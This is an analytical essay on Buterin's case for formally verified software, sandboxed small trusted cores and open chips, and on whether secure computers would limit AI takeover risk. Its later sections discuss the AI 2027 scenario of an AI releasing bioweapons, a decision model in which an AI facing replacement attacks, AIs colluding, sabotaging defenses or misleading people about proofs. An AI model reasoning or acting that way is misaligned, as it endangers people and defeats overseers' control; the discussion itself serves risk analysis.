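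Failed proofs exposed three errors. Two were in the Lean version of the rules, and the third was in the design, which rejected some safe programs. None was a security hole. The proof covers a simplified model of the language that omits several features, not the production code. Nowacki and colleagues checked the model against the real compiler by running their Lean checker on 156 programs from the compiler's tests, and the verdicts matched.

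Category Labs' work on Monad, another blockchain, is more informative about finding serious bugs. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before executing them, so they use a balance that is a few blocks old to check whether a sender can pay the fee. If the money has gone by the time the transaction runs, the whole chain halts. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes proving that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. The first proof, written by hand in July 2025, took four person-weeks. The company thinks AI agents could now cut that to less than one.

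The attempt exposed a mistake before anyone had written the code. The draft design protected only the sender's balance, but a transaction from Bob could trigger a program that emptied Alice's account. In June 2026 the company gave the same draft to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed this mistake and found a different one.

A later bug crashed a computer on Monad's test network. The design was sound, but the C++ code didn't follow it. Opus 4.8 missed the bug in repeated code reviews, but found it after Category Labs supplied a formal specification and asked for a counterexample. Much of the benefit may therefore come from writing the specification, before anyone proves anything. The company cautions that it ran only a few trials, and newer models found one of its other bugs without the proof that an older model had needed. Part of the fee check, written in Rust, remains unproved.

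In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Tobias Philipp describes a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including the TLS protocol that protects web traffic. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. Philipp supervised but wrote none of the code, and he estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. Several critical defects still got past the proofs. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues also describe agents producing thousands of lines of machine-checked code, though they call their account anecdotal.

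These results make it hard to argue that proofs still take too much work for important code, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary software. Compression, cryptography and token balances have goals that can be stated in a few lines, and most of the people involved were specialists. A hospital's booking system has hundreds of requirements that nobody has written down precisely, and those requirements change as the hospital changes. None of these projects measured whether verified software leads to fewer break-ins.

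### A small core with sandboxed edges

Buterin expects software to divide into a secure core and insecure edges, and he doesn't expect developers to prove all of it correct. The edges can contain plenty of hastily written AI code, because they run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need. The core enforces those limits, so developers should keep it small and spend the effort AI saves on making it safer. His examples of future cores are operating-system kernels, Ethereum, some hardware and the systems that control connected devices.

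A smaller core is more likely to be free of serious bugs. If careful developers leave 0.01 serious bugs per 1,000 lines, a hypothetical rate, a core of 10,000 lines contains 0.1 on average and has about a 90% chance of containing none, assuming bugs occur independently. At the same rate, a system of 50 million lines contains 500 on average. Its developers would have to lower their bug rate by a factor of 5,000 to match the small core.

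At seL4's rate, proving the large system's 50 million lines instead would take about 100,000 person-years, and even a 40-fold saving would leave 2,500. The effort wouldn't really rise in a straight line with code size, and AI is improving quickly, but the large system would still take far more work than a small trusted part.

Existing tools follow this design to different degrees. A browser runs a web page's code in a restricted process that can access files only through a more trusted part of the browser. An attacker who exploits a bug in the code that displays the page usually needs another bug to escape that process. GrapheneOS, which is based on Android, lets the owner cut off an app's internet access or limit it to chosen files, and it makes memory errors harder to exploit. It still relies on the Linux kernel, which is far too big for anyone to have proved correct.

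Qubes OS runs activities such as banking and opening email attachments in separate virtual machines, so an infected attachment can ruin its own machine without reaching the bank account. The program that keeps the machines apart, called a hypervisor, is much smaller than a full operating system. But the user has to decide which activities belong together, and a mistake there can undo the separation.

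A small trusted core can still have serious bugs. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs in a Production Hypervisor* (2026) examined pKVM, Android's hypervisor, with an agent based on OpenAI's Codex. The agent wrote specifications that a computer could run against the code, which revealed four previously unknown bugs. Some could leak a virtual machine's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's memory. These are the kind of bugs that would let an attacker escape a sandbox, and finding them this way doesn't prove that no others remain.

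A sandbox also can't protect data that a program needs for its job, so a compromised email program can still read the email. The signers in the Bybit theft had a related problem, because they relied completely on a web page outside any trusted core. If people approve payments based on what a screen shows, whatever controls the screen belongs in the core.

### Trusting the chip

A phone's secure chip is a small trusted core in hardware that stores secret keys and limits guesses at the owner's PIN. An intruder who controls the rest of the phone may still get the chip to sign something, which is why dedicated hardware wallets have their own screens. The manufacturer could also hide a circuit that leaks keys or makes them predictable, and proofs about the software wouldn't reveal it.

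Buterin has wanted to extend verification to hardware for some time. In an earlier essay, which ChainCatcher translated, he called for open designs that users can ideally check for themselves, from software down to chips. He returned to the subject on November 26, 2026, with the slogan "Not your silicon, not your keys." Rivas (2026) reports in *Who Is Vitalik Buterin?* that Buterin wants manufacturers to publish their chips' physical layouts so that investigators can compare them with the actual chips. He didn't claim that existing wallets are compromised.

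One way to make the comparison is IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ), a technique the hardware designer Andrew Huang described in 2023. Silicon lets infrared light through, so a suitable camera can photograph a chip's circuits from behind while the chip stays on its circuit board. Huang also designed *Baochip-1x*, a security chip he calls mostly open, and packaged it so that owners can inspect it this way.

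Huang explains in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) that infrared images are too blurred to show individual memory cells on a chip made with a 22-nanometer process, the one used for Baochip. Inspectors can still use the images to set an upper limit on how many bits a block of memory could hold, and therefore on how much malicious code someone could have hidden there. If the chip's layout were published, inspectors could compare the images with it, but they could still miss a change to a few transistors.

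## Whether secure computers would reduce the risk from advanced AI

In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world and a defense against each. It could hack people's computers (cyber defense), create a "super-plague" (bio defense), or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another (info defense). The list omits physical defense, although an AI that commanded enough armed robots might not need any of these methods.

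### The argument against an easy takeover

Six months later Buterin developed the idea in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Scott Alexander and others in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. It lets them infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

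Buterin doesn't dispute the scenario's fast timeline there, though he expects a slower one. His complaint is that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay about where they are, even though the same scenario has cancer and aging cured by 2029. His case for computer security has four premises:

1. A hostile AI has to hack the systems that protect people.
2. In the long run software favors defenders, because developers can find the bugs before they release the code.
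3. The defenders have AI that isn't far behind the strongest.
4. They deploy their defenses in time.

If all four hold, an attack may at least partly fail. Buterin thinks a high probability of partial failure would be enough to deter an AI that is already in a powerful position.

How well deterrence works depends on what the AI has to lose. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and its present position at s. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than s. An AI satisfied with its position, with s = 0.9, would need better than a 90% chance. One that expects its developers to replace it next month might have s = 0.1 and would attack at anything above 10%. A patient AI could also wait until the odds improved.

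Kokotajlo replied in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He conceded that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, and that good defenses could prevent a single decisive strike. But he doubted that those defenses would stop the AI from winning the war that followed.

### An AI that already has the password

In AI 2027, the dangerous AI has little need to break into computers, because its developer and the US government trust it and give it access to their systems. Even a secure computer would carry out the AI's instructions, since the AI is an authorized user.

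Even countries that keep the AI out of their systems may not be safe. Kokotajlo points out that France could have a power grid no superintelligence can hack and still lose to the robots and drones that American and Chinese factories built for the AI.

Buterin answers that physical security must be in the hands of local authorities, human or AI, that Consensus-1 doesn't control. He thinks governments might "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", the American data-analysis contractor, or might choose open-source, locally developed systems. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, suggested that even a national military could run different units on different companies' AIs. Kokotajlo expects that the US won't do this, because it would slow the country down in the race with China and officials would already believe that their AI was safe.

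Secure software is still useful against an AI with limited access. If its owners put it in a sandbox, a well-built trusted core enforces the limits. But no amount of security helps if they grant every permission it requests.

### Finding the bugs first

Buterin calls the "endgame" of computer security very favorable to defense, and acknowledges this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among experts. He supports his view with a chart showing bugs per 1,000 lines of code falling over time. The trend comes from a literature survey by a chatbot, OpenAI's Deep Research, and assumes that developers use the best security techniques.

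That is thin evidence. The total number of bugs can also rise while the bug rate falls. If the rate halves and the amount of code triples, there are 50% more bugs. Buterin expects something like this in software that isn't critical to security, where companies will use better tools to write more code, but he thinks systems that keep people alive will be different.

His reasoning about incentives is more persuasive than the chart. If good bug-finding AI is openly available, a developer can run it on every change before release, and attackers who run it later will find nothing left. This works if both sides' tools miss the same bugs. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and the developer's tool finds 90. An attacker with the same tool finds none of the other ten. An attacker whose tool also catches 90%, but whose misses are unrelated to the developer's, will find about nine of them, and one may be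 enough for an attack. A much stronger AI is likely to find bugs that the developer's tool missed, so the long-run advantage for defense depends partly on how far the strongest AI is ahead of the tools developers use.

Formal verification is less exposed to this problem, because a valid proof doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company that works on formal verification, makes the same case and argues that finding bugs faster won't be enough. Galois has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the logic holds for whatever the proof covers.

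Buterin replies to skeptics that AI 2027 imagines 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they can't write code without fatal flaws, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario supposes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks secure code is impossible, but it doesn't show that the copies would write it for us.

### The years before the software is fixed

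Buterin concedes that in the short term an attacker with exclusive use of a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs. Less powerful tools are already changing the balance between attackers and defenders. In *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, Chaliasos (2026) writes for a security firm that AI-assisted bug finding and exploit development became practical in late 2025, and that exploits have increased.

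In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier explains why the number of attackers may grow. Breaking into computers used to take years of learning, which also tended to instill professional norms. AI lets people without the skill or the norms do it. Schneier expects safeguards on commercial models to fail in the long term because people will share open models without them, and he concludes that defenders must use AI too. One reader objected that the number of unskilled attackers hardly matters, since a defense that stops one of them stops them all. That is roughly true if they all use the same tool against a fully updated system.

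Many systems aren't fully updated. When a developer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack systems that haven't installed it. Microsoft fixed the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited in March 2017, but the attack still disrupted hospitals across England two months later. AI speeds up the attackers' work. According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, a research team showed in September 2025 that it could quickly and easily reproduce hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. A hospital still has to test each update and find a time to restart its machines, and some of its equipment may come from a manufacturer that no longer issues updates.

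Cost adds to the delay. Clive Robinson, another of Schneier's readers, notes that a software developer can spread the cost of AI security work over all its customers, whereas an organization defending its own network has to pay for all of it and act much faster. He thinks only the largest organizations can afford it. Prices may fall, but small organizations also lack people who can act on what the AI finds.

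According to Crowdfund Insider (2026), Buterin is optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term but considers the transition the main problem. When the AI-risk commentator Liron Shapira gave even odds in September 2026 that Bitcoin would lose at least half its price within two years because AI had undermined confidence in its security, Buterin took the other side. He expected Bitcoin to handle most threats with ordinary software updates and said that about 90% of his wealth already depended on that view.

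A large stake shows that he is sincere, but Bitcoin is an easy case. It has expert developers, and its users lose money if they neglect security. A small water utility has neither advantage. Buterin's exchange with Shapira also took place three months before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

Buterin argues that if the strongest AI in the AI 2027 scenario can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters in the same time. Presumably it could also update old computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, doubts that defenses would arrive so quickly. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that some develop while using chatbots. People may be able to build a defense but have no reason to pay for it before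 the harm occurs.

### How far ahead the strongest AI gets

Kokotajlo thinks defenders probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead during very rapid progress. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. At least one of them would also need an AI that was really on people's side, and he expects that building one would delay a company by more than three months. In the world he imagines, the leaders absorb or crush their rivals in 2028, leaving nobody independent to build defenses.

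Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover, considered a six-month lag tolerable because factories, weapons and other physical infrastructure take years to build. His argument is reasonable for attacks that need a lot of hardware, but six months could be a very long time in hacking. The best open models are only some months behind the leading ones, though Schneier overstates their progress when he thinks small open models are already as good. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about whether a lag of some months is short enough.

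Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued that in AI 2027 the best AIs all belong to one hostile coalition, so they would be the ones designing the defenses. They could design them badly or never develop the most important ones. Davidson suggested asking human experts for the 50 most promising defenses and comparing their list with the AI's. A glaring omission from the AI's list would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on what such evidence means. He said outsiders could list good ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, but the company's failure to adopt them wouldn't convince everyone that it was acting in bad faith.

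Demski's worry only partly applies to verified software. A vaccine from an untrustworthy AI is frightening because nobody can easily tell what is wrong with it. With code, people can rely on a proof checker instead of trusting the AI, if they wrote the specification themselves. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, thinks a superintelligence would exploit bugs in the checker or lead people to misunderstand what the proof established. Small, independently written checkers make it harder to exploit bugs, but they don't prevent people from misunderstanding the proof.

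Having several strong AIs may not help if all of them are hostile, since they could work together and share the gains. Finnveden thinks such cooperation is likely. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't side with humans and expose the others in return for a reward. Finnveden favors offering such deals but doubts that people would credibly promise enough, or that they could tell which AI was telling the truth.

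Buterin largely concedes that the gap matters. He writes that defense is unrealistic in "those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". But he thinks policy can change the size of the gap, so he supports publicly available AI and opposes both the race to beat China and the assumption that open models are bad for safety. Kokotajlo agrees with him about open models, and also that creating one dominant AI and hoping it is benevolent isn't the only path. They still disagree mainly about whether anyone will keep the gap small enough, which better computer security can't settle.

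### Can one defense make up for another?

How much secure computers would reduce the risk depends on whether an AI's attacks are alternatives or steps in a single plan. Suppose hacking, plague and persuasion each have an independent 50% chance of success. If any one is enough for a takeover, the AI succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Cutting the chance of successful hacking to 5% lowers that only to about 76%, because the AI can still succeed through plague or persuasion. If the plan needs all three, the same cut lowers its chance of success from 12.5% to 1.25%.

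In Buterin's reply to AI 2027, the takeover routes he lists are closer to steps in a single takeover than to alternatives. His protections against disease work only if Consensus-1 can't immediately hack every country's defenses and can't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. If the routes were alternatives, as his list seems to present them, cyber defense alone would be of limited value.

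His own figures for disease show how this works. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne infections by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others on average. Dividing by 18 gives between 0.67 and 1, so the outbreak dies out or barely holds steady. (At the low end of his range, a factor of 10, it would still spread.)

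Now suppose the AI hacks the testing network so that it reports nothing. The combined factor falls to 6, each case produces two or three more, and the epidemic grows. Secure computers would have kept the tests running. Strong security can therefore preserve a good bio defense, but secure computers can't stop a pathogen themselves, so they wouldn't prevent an epidemic in a city with no filters or tests.

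### Slowing dangerous AI as well

People in AI safety made the criticism of Buterin's 2023 essay that he found most compelling. They said that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build all these defenses, and governments must also slow down the dangerous work. *d/acc: one year later* offers two ways to do that.

Buterin's first choice is legal liability, which he likes because it doesn't depend on guesses about technology. California's SB-1047 bill relied on such a guess when it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin would hold users liable first, because they decide what an AI does. Since many users couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster, he would also accept holding companies liable if they develop AI or offer it as a service.

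Buterin also proposes liability for the owners and operators of any equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, while causing a catastrophe. This would give a company that runs a data center or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it, even if the company had nothing to do with AI.

Liability deters firms least from the largest harms. Suppose a firm worth $50 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that hackers will use its equipment to cause $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected cost is only $50,000. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap. Small operators might respond by moving everything to a few large cloud companies, which would create the kind of concentrated power d/acc is meant to avoid. Lawsuits also don't reach militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of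 an AI catastrophe.

If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. One way to do it works like this:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, though not in consumer devices. The chip holds the public keys of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
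2. Every week, each body signs a message that allows the hardware to keep running.
3. The chip checks for all three signatures. If one is missing, the hardware stops.

The message doesn't name a particular device, so the same three signatures work for everyone, and the bodies can't let one laboratory continue while they stop the rest. Buterin suggests that the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would prevent the bodies from passing them privately to a favored army.

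The signatures ensure that an approval is genuine, current and the same for everyone, as long as the keys stay secret and nobody tampers with the chip. They can't make governments adopt the scheme, and they can't stop a country with its own factories from making chips without the lock. Buterin proposes random inspections, but a state would have to admit the inspectors. Somebody also has to choose the three bodies, which have to recognize the danger in time and resist pressure to keep signing.

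Requiring all three signatures also lets any one body halt the world's industrial AI, including the systems defenders use to find bugs. An attacker could try to cause a halt by knocking one body offline for a week. If two signatures were enough, the AI could keep running with one body offline, but a pause would need two bodies to agree.

Noah Weinberger, a political science student in the LessWrong discussion, doubted that a binding treaty on advanced AI could get past the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members. Once Buterin's chip was in place, a veto would have the opposite effect, because refusing to sign would stop the machines. But putting the chip in place would still require the agreement that Weinberger doubts is possible.

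Buterin calls both measures temporary because he expects that, within about five years, a laptop will be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. The measures are meant to give defenses more time to develop. Cyber defense could also help here, because methods for checking chips for hidden circuits are useful for verifying compliance with a treaty on AI hardware.

### Blockchains and private payments

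Secure software matters much more to this argument than blockchains do. A blockchain can't keep an intruder out of a power station. It is useful for publishing the chip signatures, but that use is secondary. Buterin's strongest claim for the blockchain industry is that it helps indirectly, by paying for security tools that also protect everyone else.

Private payments could also help a hostile AI. A blockchain accepts any valid signature, regardless of who or what made it, so an AI with a secret key can hold and spend money without a bank account. It could rent computers or hire people who didn't know whom they were working for. Investigators can trace payments on an open ledger, but strong privacy would prevent that.

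It is unclear how much this adds to the danger. An AI could use stolen bank accounts or a human accomplice instead, and an AI that a government already trusted would have little need for secret funds. The same feature might also help people make deals with AIs. Finnveden remarked in passing that an AI with modest wants might settle for "a big bitcoin wallet", which it could hold before any country gave it legal rights.
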